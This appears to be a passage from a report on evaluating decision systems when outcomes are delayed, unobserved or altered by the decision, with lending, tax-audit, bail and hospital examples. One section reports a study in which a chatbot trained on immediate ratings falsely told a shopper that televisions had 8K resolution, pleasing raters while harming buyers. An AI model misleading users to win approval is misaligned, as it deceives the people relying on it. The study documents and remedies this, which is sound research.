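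The point holds without the simulation, because groups with identical applications can default at different rates. Solozobov concludes that organisations need regular checks against true outcomes, at intervals shorter than the longest gap they can tolerate. A bank can learn some outcomes sooner by phoning a sample of cardholders to ask whether they made a payment, but a lender has no such shortcut. Evidence from systems in everyday use would be more useful than another simulation, but *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* found that many of the 44 studies it reviewed only propose designs or prototypes, and that fewer test them in realistic conditions.

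### The surrogate index

Early events after a decision can also help predict its later outcome. A borrower who misses the second payment is more likely to default than one who makes it. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines such early signs to estimate the long-term effect of a change.

Suppose the lender wants to know whether raising its maximum loan from £5,000 to £8,000 would increase defaults. It offers the higher limit to a random half of its approved applicants and records their first three months of payments. It then takes three steps:

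1. In the records of older loans, it estimates how the probability of default within a year depends on the first three months of payments and on what it knew at the start.
2. It applies that formula to each borrower in the experiment. The resulting prediction is the borrower's surrogate index.
3. It subtracts the average index of the borrowers with the old limit from the average of those with the new one.

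The result equals the true effect on defaults under three assumptions. The first, unconfoundedness, holds here because the lender chose the two halves at random. The second, surrogacy, requires that the higher limit affect default only through the early payments. It fails if people with larger loans pay on time for three months but run out of savings in the eighth. The third, comparability, requires that the same early payments imply the same risk of default among the older loans as in the experiment. A recession that began between the older loans and the experiment would violate it.

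*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that a hidden cause can distort the estimate even when the whole effect passes through the early signs. For example, borrowers with savings tend to pay on time both early and late. Early payment therefore looks more protective in the old records than it is, and a reminder that gets everyone to make the first payments will seem to prevent more defaults than it does. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) offers a version of the method for such hidden causes. Athey and colleagues also show that the two datasets used here can't test the surrogacy assumption, because neither contains both the change and the long-term outcome.

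Athey and colleagues tried the method on a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s whose long-term effect they already knew. In Riverside, 4,405 welfare recipients had been randomly assigned to be eligible for the programme's services and 1,040 to be ineligible. Over nine years the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. They set the later Riverside outcomes aside and learned the link between early and late outcomes from 13,725 people in three other places. The table compares their estimates with a naive one, which assumes that the early effect on employment will last.

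| Quarters of early data | Surrogate index (points) | Naive estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 6.1 | 11.7 |
| 12 | 6.5 | 10.8 |

With six quarters of data, the index came close to the nine-year result, while the naive estimate was almost double that result because the programme's effect faded. The index did this even though Riverside pushed people to take any job, while the other sites put more weight on training. But someone working at the time would not have known that six quarters were enough and three were too few. Athey and colleagues therefore want researchers to build a library of early measures that have worked across many programmes.

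Online companies have more experience of this kind because they run thousands of experiments. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) reports that at Netflix, launch decisions based on an index built from two weeks of data matched those based on two months of data in about 95% of cases. However, using the index would have led Netflix to launch only 65% of the changes that it would have launched based on the longer data. Agreement was still high overall because most of the tested changes did not merit a launch.

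*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The experts agreed that short-term and long-term effects are rarely opposite, but the exceptions include changes to content quality. When Facebook removed quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users, those users were more active after one month but less active after two years. If Facebook had stopped the experiment at one month, it would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the long-term effect. The paper concludes that there is no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment.

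A lender can also use past experiments instead of individual records. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) relates the long-term effects of many earlier experiments to their short-term effects, which relaxes both the surrogacy and comparability assumptions. The method needs at least as many experiments as there are short-term measurements, and usually far more, but few lenders have run dozens of year-long experiments. Even a perfect surrogate index would give the lender only the average effect of the higher limit, which could justify a revision but would not identify any particular loan as a mistake.

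### Feedback after the consequences

Companies that train chatbots on people's ratings face a similar delay, because people often rate advice before they have acted on it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they prefer more likely. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the rating comes after the consequences in *RLHS*.

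Their main experiment was a simulated shop. The chatbot could look up the price and eight features of three products, and customers had to ask it for this information. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution, for example. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1. A larger language model played the customers and rated the chatbot, which provided 10,000 comparisons for training. In the RLHF version, the larger model gave its rating straight after the conversation. In the other version, which Liang and colleagues call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), it was given the outcome of the purchase before rating the chatbot.

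When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose during training but their actual benefit fell below zero. With hindsight ratings, both rose. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings told a customer that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, while the one trained on hindsight ratings correctly said that none did.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one chatbot or the other. Right after the conversation, they rated the RLHF chatbot 3.74 out of 5 on average and the RLHS chatbot 3.69. Once buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, the averages were 2.65 for RLHF and 3.71 for RLHS. The average benefit was −0.16 with RLHF and 0.43 with RLHS. The regret rate, based on whether buyers kept or returned the product, was 64% with RLHF and 23% with RLHS. A company that collected only immediate ratings would have had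 no reason to prefer the more truthful chatbot.

The improvement carried over to other tasks, although the RLHF and RLHS versions had both trained only on shopping. On a set of tests for made-up information, where a higher score is better, the original model averaged 0.44, the RLHF version 0.43 and the RLHS version 0.50.

Simulated consequences can help even when the simulation is imperfect. An overoptimistic sales pitch can raise a customer's expectations, but it can't change a simulated outcome that ignores the pitch, so the chatbot gains nothing from exaggerating. The experiment was a favourable case, however, because the participants shopped to meet requirements that the researchers had given them. Liang and colleagues caution that longer chains of consequences may need more elaborate simulations. The product's features were also on file before the conversation began, so hindsight only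 revealed existing facts. A lender has no record of which of this month's borrowers will lose their jobs, and if it simulated their defaults with its own model, the simulation would only reproduce the model's 5% estimate.

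## Outcomes that the decision keeps from being observed

After twelve months the lender knows which of its 7,000 borrowers defaulted, but it will never know which of the 3,000 refused applicants would have repaid.

### Wrong approvals and wrong refusals

An organisation's decisions can determine which cases get a label, which researchers call the problem of selective labels. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) give three examples in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*. A court learns whether a defendant would commit misconduct before trial only if it grants bail. A bank learns whether a borrower would repay only if it lends. Some health outcomes become known only for patients who receive treatment or stay in contact with the hospital. As D’Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the data for judging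 a new decision system therefore come from the system it is meant to improve.

A wrong approval can end in a default, which gives the lender a reason to review the file, but a wrong refusal produces no such event. The lender's software understated 200 incomes, and the lender discovered the fault only because it was looking for the cause of something else. If the software had overstated those incomes, extra defaults would have appeared within the year. Some refused applicants complain or appeal, but they may not be typical of the rest.

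This asymmetry favours stricter limits. Suppose 420 of the 7,000 borrowers default, or 6%. The lender then tightens its limit, and the new limit would have excluded 1,000 of these borrowers, including 120 who defaulted. With the same applicants, the recorded default rate would fall to 300 in 6,000, or 5%. The manager could report an improvement, although the lender would also have refused 880 people who repaid.

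Fraud checks have the opposite asymmetry. A tax agency finds out that it audited an honest person when the audit turns up nothing, but it doesn't find out about the dishonest people it didn't audit.

Selective labels also make models look better than they are. In a simulation in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024), the default rate among applicants accepted by a model was about 1.4% when the model was tested on past borrowers and about 21% when it was tested on new applicants. The test on past borrowers was easier because earlier versions of the model had already rejected the applicants who looked riskiest.

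### The widest possible range

Without assuming anything about the refused applicants, the lender can still put bounds on the default rate for all 10,000. If every refused applicant would have repaid, the rate is 420 / 10,000, or 4.2%. If every one of them would have defaulted, it is (420 + 3,000) / 10,000, or 34.2%. The gap between these worst-case bounds is 30 percentage points, which is the share of applicants the lender refused. Ten times as many applications would not narrow the gap at the same refusal rate. A lender that approved 90% of applicants would have a gap of 10 points.

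Some comparisons don't depend on the missing outcomes. Suppose a new model would differ from the old one only in refusing 300 people the old model approved, 60 of whom defaulted. The lender knows the outcome of every case on which the two models disagree, so it can compare the models. It can't do this for a new model that would approve 300 people the old model refused.

Liu and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong classifications in each of two groups, and fairness by how similar the two groups' approval rates are. For some existing algorithms, they show how to build a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes would have been. Their October 2026 draft does not apply the theory to real data.

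### Filling in the missing outcomes

Lenders have long tried to guess whether refused applicants would have repaid, a practice known as reject inference. Suppose staff decide the borderline cases and approve 600 of 1,000 applicants with similar files. Of those 600, 60 default. The simplest form of reject inference applies the same 10% default rate to the 400 refused applicants and adds 40 inferred defaults to the data.

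The method assumes that the outcomes are missing at random. With X for the recorded data, y for the outcome and a = 1 for an approval, this means

P(a = 1 | X, y) = P(a = 1 | X).

The assumption is that, among people with the same recorded data, those who would default are no more likely to be refused than those who would repay. It fails if staff know something that isn't in the data. Kozodoi and colleagues mention applicants whom staff refuse because of a county court judgment that the model doesn't use. If the 400 refused applicants had such judgments, perhaps 25% of them would have defaulted, and the correct number to add would be 100.

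When software decides alone and uses only the recorded data, this problem disappears, but another arises. Nobody with a score above the limit gets a loan, so no approved applicants have similar scores to those refused. The lender has to extrapolate from safer applicants to estimate whether the refused ones would have repaid.

Kozodoi and colleagues tested several methods on small loans in Spain from the company Monedo. They had 39,579 accepted applications, 18,047 refused ones, and 1,967 that the company had picked at random from all applications and approved. They counted a loan as bad if the borrower fell behind for at least three months in a row. Of the accepted loans, 39% were bad, compared with 66% of those approved at random.

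They trained models with each method and used the random loans to estimate the bad rate, the share of loans that would go bad if a lender accepted the 20% to 40% of applicants whom the model rated safest. A model trained only on accepted loans gave a bad rate of 23.9%. Giving more weight to accepted applicants who resembled the general population lowered it only to 23.5%, and labelling every refused applicant as bad raised it to 31.4%. If Monedo accepted about 30% of its applicants, the middle of its historical range, and the samples are comparable, roughly 78% of the refused applicants would have defaulted, so more than a fifth of those labels were wrong.

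Their own method did best, at 22.1%. It sets aside the refused applicants who are most and least like past borrowers. A simple model then labels only the cases it is most confident about, and a stronger model trains on the enlarged data. The process repeats until the results stop improving. Labelling fewer people worked better than labelling everyone, because wrong labels did more harm than leaving cases out.

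Reject inference was more useful for testing a model than for training one. To test a model, Kozodoi and colleagues repeatedly drew a random outcome for each refused applicant, using the probability implied by an existing score, and measured performance on accepted and refused applicants together. This reduced the typical error in predicting the bad rate from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3. In a profit calculation with average loans of $375 and a loss of half the amount owed on each default, better training was worth $2.97 per loan and better testing $29.27. The test still relies on scores from a model trained without any refused applicants' outcomes, although in the simulations even quite poor scores gave better estimates than leaving refused applicants out.

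### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

When people who decide similar cases differ in how strict they are, the more lenient decisions show outcomes that would otherwise go unobserved. Suppose the lender has two loan officers and sends each of them 10,000 applications at random. The strict officer approves 7,000, of whom 420 default, and the lenient officer approves 8,000, of whom 580 default. Random assignment gives both officers about the same mix of applicants. If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would, plus 1,000 more, those 1,000 account for 160 defaults, a rate of 16%. The worst-case range for the default rate among all applicants also narrows, to between 5.8% and 25.8%.

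The lender can also use the lenient officer's loans to test software. The software scores those 8,000 borrowers and drops the 1,000 with the highest risk scores. If the remaining 7,000 include only 350 defaults, the software has done better than the strict officer at the same approval rate, and every outcome in the comparison was observed. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with a 2017 evaluation method that uses differences between decision-makers to avoid guessing all the missing outcomes.

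The most developed use of the idea concerns bail. In *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025) studied New York City, where defendants are assigned to judges almost at random. They show that algorithmic discrimination arises when the algorithm's inputs differ systematically between groups, even among people who would behave the same way if released. Measuring those differences requires some knowledge of how detained defendants would have behaved, and the variation between judges helps to estimate this. They then removed the measured differences from the inputs. The resulting algorithms no longer discriminated, and they predicted misconduct more accurately because they also corrected for the missing outcomes.

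This approach fails if the more lenient officer gets easier cases, so it needs random assignment. It can also fail when the officers disagree about which applicants are likely to repay. If the strict officer approves 500 people whom the lenient one would refuse, the 160 extra defaults come from comparing two groups that only partly overlap, and 16% is no longer the default rate of any one group. Even in the best case, the lender learns nothing about the 2,000 applicants whom both officers refuse. A lender that uses one model with one threshold has no strict and lenient versions to compare. It could compare the months before and after it changed the threshold, but the applicants may have changed too.

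### Limiting how different the refused can be

Reject inference treats refused applicants as exactly like similar approved ones, and worst-case bounds allow them to be completely different. A lender can also choose something in between. In *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026), a number Γ (gamma) limits how far the odds of an outcome may differ between hidden and observed cases with the same recorded data. If p is the observed default rate, the hidden rate must lie between

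p / (p + Γ(1 − p)) and Γp / (1 − p + Γp).

For the 400 borderline applicants whom staff refused, p is 10%. With Γ = 1, the hidden default rate is also 10%, as in reject inference. With Γ = 2, it lies between 5.3% and 18.2%, or between 21 and 73 defaults. Worst-case bounds would run from 0 to 400 defaults.

The lender can't determine the right value of Γ from its records. If court judgments pushed the true rate to 25%, the lender would need Γ = 3 for its range to include that rate, and a lender that chose 2 would have a precise range that excluded it. According to Liu and colleagues, Rambachan and colleagues (2025) offer a broader framework that bounds a model's performance under various restrictions on how cases are selected. All such methods make the assumption explicit, so a critic can ask for the result with a larger Γ.

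Mansouri also worked out which hidden outcomes are most worth recovering when some can be traced, as might happen when a hospital lacks records for patients who went elsewhere for later care. The best candidates are cases whose outcome is very uncertain and would make a large difference to the measured error, relative to the cost of finding it. Mansouri tested this by concealing known loan repayments. Recovering about 16% of the concealed outcomes, best candidates first, removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about how often and how badly the model exceeded a chosen level of error, compared with 16% when outcomes were recovered at random. But tracing works only for outcomes that exist, so it can't show whether an applicant would have repaid a loan that no lender made.

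### Random acceptance

The lender can produce the missing outcomes by approving some of the people it would refuse. Suppose it picks 150 of the 3,000 at random, lends to them on its ordinary terms and sees 30 of them default within the year. The estimated default rate for the whole refused group is 20%. Its standard error is

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 150) ≈ 3.3 percentage points,

and the usual 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, or about 6.4 points. The rate for the refused group therefore probably lies between 13.6% and 26.4%. For all 10,000 applicants the estimate is (420 + 600) / 10,000, or 10.2%, with a range of 8.3% to 12.1%. The worst-case range was 4.2% to 34.2%.

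The method doesn't require a theory of why people default, but the 150 applicants must be chosen entirely at random. It fails if staff quietly remove the applicants who worry them most. It is also slow, because the lender must wait to see whether the new loans are repaid.

If the lender loses £1,000 on each default and earns £200 on each loan that is repaid, the 150 loans cost it £6,000 overall (£30,000 in losses minus £24,000 in earnings). Halving the margin of error would take four times as many loans. Only about 10 of the 150 loans would go to the 200 self-employed applicants whose incomes the software misread, and the lender could learn very little from so few. It could instead approve one in five of the self-employed applicants and one in fifty of the others, then count each self-employed borrower as five people and each other borrower as fifty.

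Suppose 20% of 3,000 refused applicants would have defaulted, and the lender's limit is 15%. The group as a whole was too risky, even though 2,400 of them would have repaid. The lender should look separately at applicants whose predicted risk was just above the limit. If only 8% of them would have defaulted, the threshold or the score is too strict for them, and the lender has a reason to revise it. The lender still won't know which individuals would have repaid.

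### Random tax audits

Most audits by the US tax agency, the IRS, target returns that look suspicious, but its long-running National Research Program audits a random sample almost line by line. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) explains that this sample is free of the selection bias that affects targeted audits, so researchers can use it to estimate how common underreporting is in the population. The sample is stratified, with weights like those in the lender's example.

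*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) combines nearly 72,000 random audits with data on about 780,000 audits and 148 million tax returns. Because the IRS doesn't record race, the paper estimates it from names and neighbourhoods. It finds that the agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment for workers on low and moderate incomes.

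One possible explanation was that Black claimants underreported more tax. Targeted audits alone couldn't settle this, because they don't cover the returns that the agency passed over. The random audits show roughly how common each level of underreporting is among all of a group's returns. Suppose 10% of a group's returns are wrong by a certain amount, 30% of its audited returns are wrong by that amount, and the agency audits 2% of the group. The agency then audits 6% of the group's returns with that error (0.3 × 0.02 / 0.1). Elzayn and colleagues did this calculation for each level of underreporting and found a higher audit rate for Black claimants at every level.

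They then treated the randomly audited EITC returns as a small population in which they knew every audit result. They ranked the returns in different ways, selected the top 1.45% (the agency's actual audit rate for EITC claimants) and looked at who would have been audited.

| How the returns are chosen | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual audits, tax year 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
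| Largest predicted overclaim of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest predicted underreporting of all kinds | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest true underreporting of all kinds | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The agency's main program for selecting these claimants looked for overclaimed credits, and a simulated model with that target produced a disparity close to the real one. Choosing returns by total underreporting reversed the disparity, because the largest amounts came from people who hid business income, and they were disproportionately not Black. The average return chosen by predicted total underreporting was wrong by $10,164, compared with $5,952 for returns chosen by predicted credit overclaims, although auditing the first group would cost more. As with the health software that predicted costs, the choice of target caused much of the harm, and here only randomly chosen cases could show what would have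 been found with a different target.

The first version of the study appeared in January 2023. That September, Danny Werfel (2023), then the IRS commissioner, announced in *Prepared Remarks* that the agency would substantially reduce its postal audits of people claiming refundable credits, update its risk scores, test two new ways of selecting EITC returns and pursue dishonest tax preparers. None of these steps involved revisiting audits the agency had already completed.

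A year later TACRE, an advisory committee to the US Treasury, called the changes promising in its *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024), but couldn't yet judge whether they would work. In May 2025 TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector general for tax, gave more detail in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). The IRS had largely replaced its old scoring model with a new one and had significantly cut EITC audits. One of the two pilots, which began in August 2024, followed up the finding about business income by targeting business expenses. The IRS had also filled in many missing parental records, whose absence had made it harder to confirm some Black and Hispanic parents' claims. But it had no results to report and had set no measurable goal for reducing the disparity. It agreed to monitor the demographics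 of its audits every year.

### Objections to random acceptance

Random acceptance uses some people to learn about others. In the lender's experiment, 30 people default on loans that the lender expected to be risky, and they may end up with debts and a damaged credit record. Because the lender uses a lottery, it can also treat two applicants with the same score unequally. Random audits burden people whom nobody suspects. Elzayn and colleagues note that audits usually freeze a refund while they last, which is hardest on the poorest taxpayers. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) lists avoiding needless audits among the aims that an agency must balance against the need for an estimate for the whole population.

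The reply is that refusing everyone above the limit also harms people, whom nobody counts. In the experiment, 120 people receive a loan they wanted and repay it. If the results show that the limit is too strict, thousands of later applicants benefit. The lottery gives every refused applicant the same chance of a loan, whereas a threshold separates people at 14.9% and 15.1% based on a difference the model can't reliably measure.

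This reply is convincing for small loans where the borrower could absorb a default, and much weaker when a borrower who defaults could lose their home. The lender can reduce the harm, but most precautions also make the evidence worse. If it leaves out the 500 riskiest applicants, their outcomes stay unknown and the worst-case range for all 10,000 is still at least 5 percentage points wide. If it asks for consent, those who agree may differ from those who decline. If it promises not to collect unpaid debts, more people may stop paying, and the experiment no longer measures how they would behave with an ordinary loan. Capping the size of the loans also makes the results less informative about ordinary loans. The lender should decide which of these losses of information to accept before it sees the results.

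A court can't release defendants at random if it believes some of them will kill someone. This is one reason bail researchers rely on existing differences between judges.

### Recovery after cardiac arrest

Doctors face a still harder version of the problem when a patient remains in a coma after cardiac arrest. If they expect no recovery, they may withdraw life support, and the patient dies. The death doesn't show whether the patient would have woken up with more time.

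Shen and colleagues studied 2,497 such patients treated at one American medical centre between 2010 and 2022. The outcome was usable for 1,068 of them, of whom 726 regained consciousness and left hospital alive and 342 had a poor outcome. Nobody could know the other 1,429 patients' prospects of recovery, because life support had been withdrawn in 867 cases, and in 562 the patient's organs failed or the heart stopped again before the brain could recover.

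The recovery rate would be 29% if none of the 1,429 patients without a usable outcome could have recovered, and 86% if all of them could have. Among patients with a usable outcome it is 68%, but doctors had continued treating many of those patients because their chances looked better. Counting every death as a failure to recover doesn't solve the problem, because a model trained that way largely predicts when doctors used to stop treatment.

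In an earlier study, three to five specialists read a summary of each of the 1,429 cases and estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. Most estimates were 1% or less. Shen and colleagues used these estimates to train and test models, but kept the estimates separate from the real outcomes. The table shows three of the models. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a patient who recovered above one who did not, and a lower Brier score is better.

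| Training | AUROC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from specialists, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderate weight on specialists | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Strong weight on specialists | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

The three models have nearly the same AUROC. The first gives patients with unknown outcomes a much better chance of recovery than the specialists did, and a hospital that tested it only on known outcomes would not notice this. The two models that used the specialists' estimates were closer to the specialists, but their predictions were too low for patients who did recover. Predicting a 68% chance for every patient with a known outcome would give a Brier score of 0.218, which is better than either of these two models.

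Nobody can say which model is right about the 1,429. The specialists may share the pessimism that led their colleagues to withdraw treatment, and Shen and colleagues warn against treating agreement with them as accuracy. Random acceptance would mean keeping some patients on life support by lottery, against the judgment of their doctors and perhaps the wishes of their families. Hospitals differ in how readily they withdraw treatment, so comparing them could show what happens to some patients who get more time. But patients aren't assigned to hospitals at random, and the comparison can't show what would have happened to patients whose treatment every hospital would withdraw. A reviewer of one of the 867 withdrawals can check whether the doctors had the right test results and followed their protocol, but not whether the patient would have woken up.

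## Decisions that change the outcomes they are judged by

Even the outcomes the lender can observe may mislead it, since some borrowers may have defaulted only because it charged them a higher interest rate.

### Performativity

A prediction is performative if it affects the outcome it predicts, either directly or through a decision based on it. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, write the probability of the outcome as p*(x, ŷ), where x is the case and ŷ is the prediction about it. For example, a borrower might have a 6% chance of default at the interest rate a lender charges borrowers classed as low-risk, and an 8% chance at the rate it charges those classed as high-risk. The borrower's risk then depends on how the model classifies them, so there is no single default risk for the model to estimate.

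*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts how the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecast can still come true after publication. Suppose a candidate wins 54% of the vote if a poll predicts 50%, and 58% if it predicts 60%. If the result changes smoothly with the forecast, some forecast between 50% and 60% must be exactly right. If the relationship is linear, that forecast is about 57%. The pollster can publish it and be correct, even though the poll wins the candidate some of those votes.

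A self-fulfilling prediction makes the predicted outcome more likely, as when a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and therefore displays it prominently. A self-defeating prediction makes the outcome less likely, as when drivers fill up a road because a traffic service predicted it would be quiet.

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, distinguish five kinds of feedback loop by what the decision changes:

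- Sampling loop: the decision changes who applies. People from a group that the lender often refuses may stop applying.
- Individual loop: the decision changes the person. An applicant who can't borrow to repair a van may lose work and become a worse risk.
- Feature loop: the decision changes the recorded data about the person. A repaid loan raises a credit score.
- Model loop: the decision changes which cases enter the training data, as with selective labels.
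- Outcome loop: the decision changes the outcome itself, as when a higher interest rate leads to a default.

Several loops can operate at once, and some reduce errors. In a simulated recommendation system, Pagan and colleagues started with data that underestimated one group's interest in an item, and the feature loop removed the error as new clicks came in. They also classified 24 papers on feedback, only one of which dealt with the outcome loop.

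### Accurate models that harm patients

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, then treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would benefit most.

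Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. When all 200 received radiotherapy, 60 patients in the slow-growing group and 40 in the fast-growing group survived for six months. Under the new policy, 60 patients in the slow-growing group still survive, but only 20 in the fast-growing group do. The model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because survival now differs more between the groups. A manager who tracked only AUROC would report an improvement even though 20 more patients died within six months.

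A good policy can also make a model look worse. Suppose a clinic starts giving medication to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack. Among 100 high-risk patients, heart attacks fall from 20 to 10, and among 100 low-risk patients they stay at eight. The model's AUROC falls from 0.62 to 0.53. If the clinic judged the model by its AUROC, it might withdraw a model whose use had prevented ten heart attacks.

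A change in AUROC therefore means different things depending on whom the clinic treated before and whom it treats now:

| Patients treated under the model | Patients treated before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those at high risk | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Those at high risk | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| Those with a good outlook | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Those with a good outlook | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |

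Van Amsterdam and colleagues derive these results for a simple setting, in which the model uses one yes-or-no characteristic and the mix of patients stays the same. They leave more complicated models, and earlier policies that varied between patients, to later work. In their simulations, the AUROC of harmful models sometimes rose by more than 0.1, even when the treatment helped on average.

Comparing predicted with observed rates would reveal a change in the radiotherapy example, since the model predicted 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% of those patients survived. The same check would also raise an alarm at the heart clinic, where the change was good. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, the hospital has either kept the same treatment for a group or changed it where treatment makes no difference.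 Requiring calibration to stay unchanged would therefore rule out any model that affects patients' outcomes.

### Updating a model after doctors have acted on it

The hospital may respond to the 20% survival rate by retraining its model on the new data. The new model will predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so withholding radiotherapy will seem even more reasonable.

When people act on a prediction and prevent the predicted outcome, retraining on the results makes the risk look smaller than it is. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a score for emergency hospital admissions. Doctors see from the score that a certain drug raises the risk, so they take patients off it and admissions fall. If analysts then fit a new model to the patients' original prescriptions and their later admissions,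 the drug will seem safer than it is. Similarly, a successful vaccination campaign can make influenza look too rare to vaccinate against.

Suppose a group of patients has a 30% risk without treatment and 10% with it, and doctors treat anyone with a predicted risk above 15%. The first model predicts 30%, so the doctors treat the group and the risk falls to 10%. The model updated on this new data predicts 10%, so the doctors stop treating the group and the risk returns to 30%. If the hospital keeps updating the model this way, the group goes untreated every second period, even though each model correctly describes the data from the period before.

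Liley and colleagues analyse a version without a sharp threshold. Let h(z) be the risk that remains after doctors have acted on a predicted risk of z. Doctors do more when the prediction is higher, so h falls as z rises, and exactly one prediction equals the risk that remains. If the slope of h at that point is −1 or below, repeated updating normally leaves the predictions alternating permanently between two values. With weaker responses the predictions can settle. For example, if the remaining risk is 30% minus half the predicted risk, successive models predict 30%, 15%, 22.5% and so on, getting closer to 20%.

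The 20% is the risk to patients whose doctors have acted on a prediction of 20%. A doctor who mistakes it for the risk without treatment will treat too little. Liley and colleagues also show that predictions do not generally settle at the point that prevents the most harm for a given amount of treatment. They construct a case in which a better fitting method lowers the observed accuracy, which could lead a hospital to reject that method. One of their remedies, which matters when an organisation revises a system, is to withhold the score for a random group of patients.

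### Retraining a lender's model

Suppose the lender charges more when it predicts more defaults, and that the higher payments push some borrowers into default. The actual default rate is

4% + ½ × predicted rate.

The lender first predicts that 4% of its borrowers will default, and a year later 6% have. It retrains the model to predict 6% and raises its interest rates, after which 7% default. The next two rounds give default rates of 7.5% and 7.75%. The distance from 8% halves each time. At 8%, retraining would no longer change the prediction, because 4% plus half of 8% is 8%.

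The lender then expects 560 defaults among 7,000 borrowers and gets 560, although 280 of them happened only because of the higher prices. Once the rate has settled, comparing predicted and actual defaults will not reveal this. In the earlier years, more borrowers defaulted than the lender predicted, but this looked like the result of a model that underestimated risk. The lender responded by predicting more defaults, which raised prices and caused more borrowers to default.

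### When retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general condition under which retraining settles. Let θ stand for the numbers that define a model, and let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results when an organisation uses that model. At each round, the organisation picks the model with the smallest average loss, or prediction error, on the data that its last model produced:

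θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises the average loss on D(θ(t)).

A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε × β / γ < 1.

The three quantities have the following meanings:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. It limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. They measure the movement by the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance by which one would have to shift the data points to turn one distribution into the other.
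- β is the smoothness of the loss. Each case pulls the model in some direction during training, and β limits how much that pull can change when the case or the model changes by one unit.
- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, which is a minimum for how sharply it curves upwards around the best model. In a steep-sided bowl the lowest point moves little when something disturbs the bowl, whereas in a nearly flat one it can move a long way.

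Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the lender's example, the model is one number, the predicted rate p. Raising p by one percentage point raises the default rate by half a point, so ε is 0.5. For the squared error (y − p)², β and γ are both 2. The factor is therefore 0.5 × 2 / 2 = 0.5, and the distance from 8% halves every year. If the default rate were instead 4% plus 1.2 times the predicted rate, the factor would be 1.2, and predictions that started at 4% would rise to 8.8%, 14.6% and 21.5% over the next three years.

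Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the three requirements doesn't hold. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise states that convergence is then not guaranteed. This is a serious limitation because so many automated decisions depend on a threshold. Suppose a school helps all students whose predicted chance of graduating is below one half, and that those students graduate only if they get help. If the model predicts 0, the school helps them and they all graduate. After retraining, the model predicts 1, so the school stops helping and none of them graduate. With further retraining, the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever, and no single prediction is stable.

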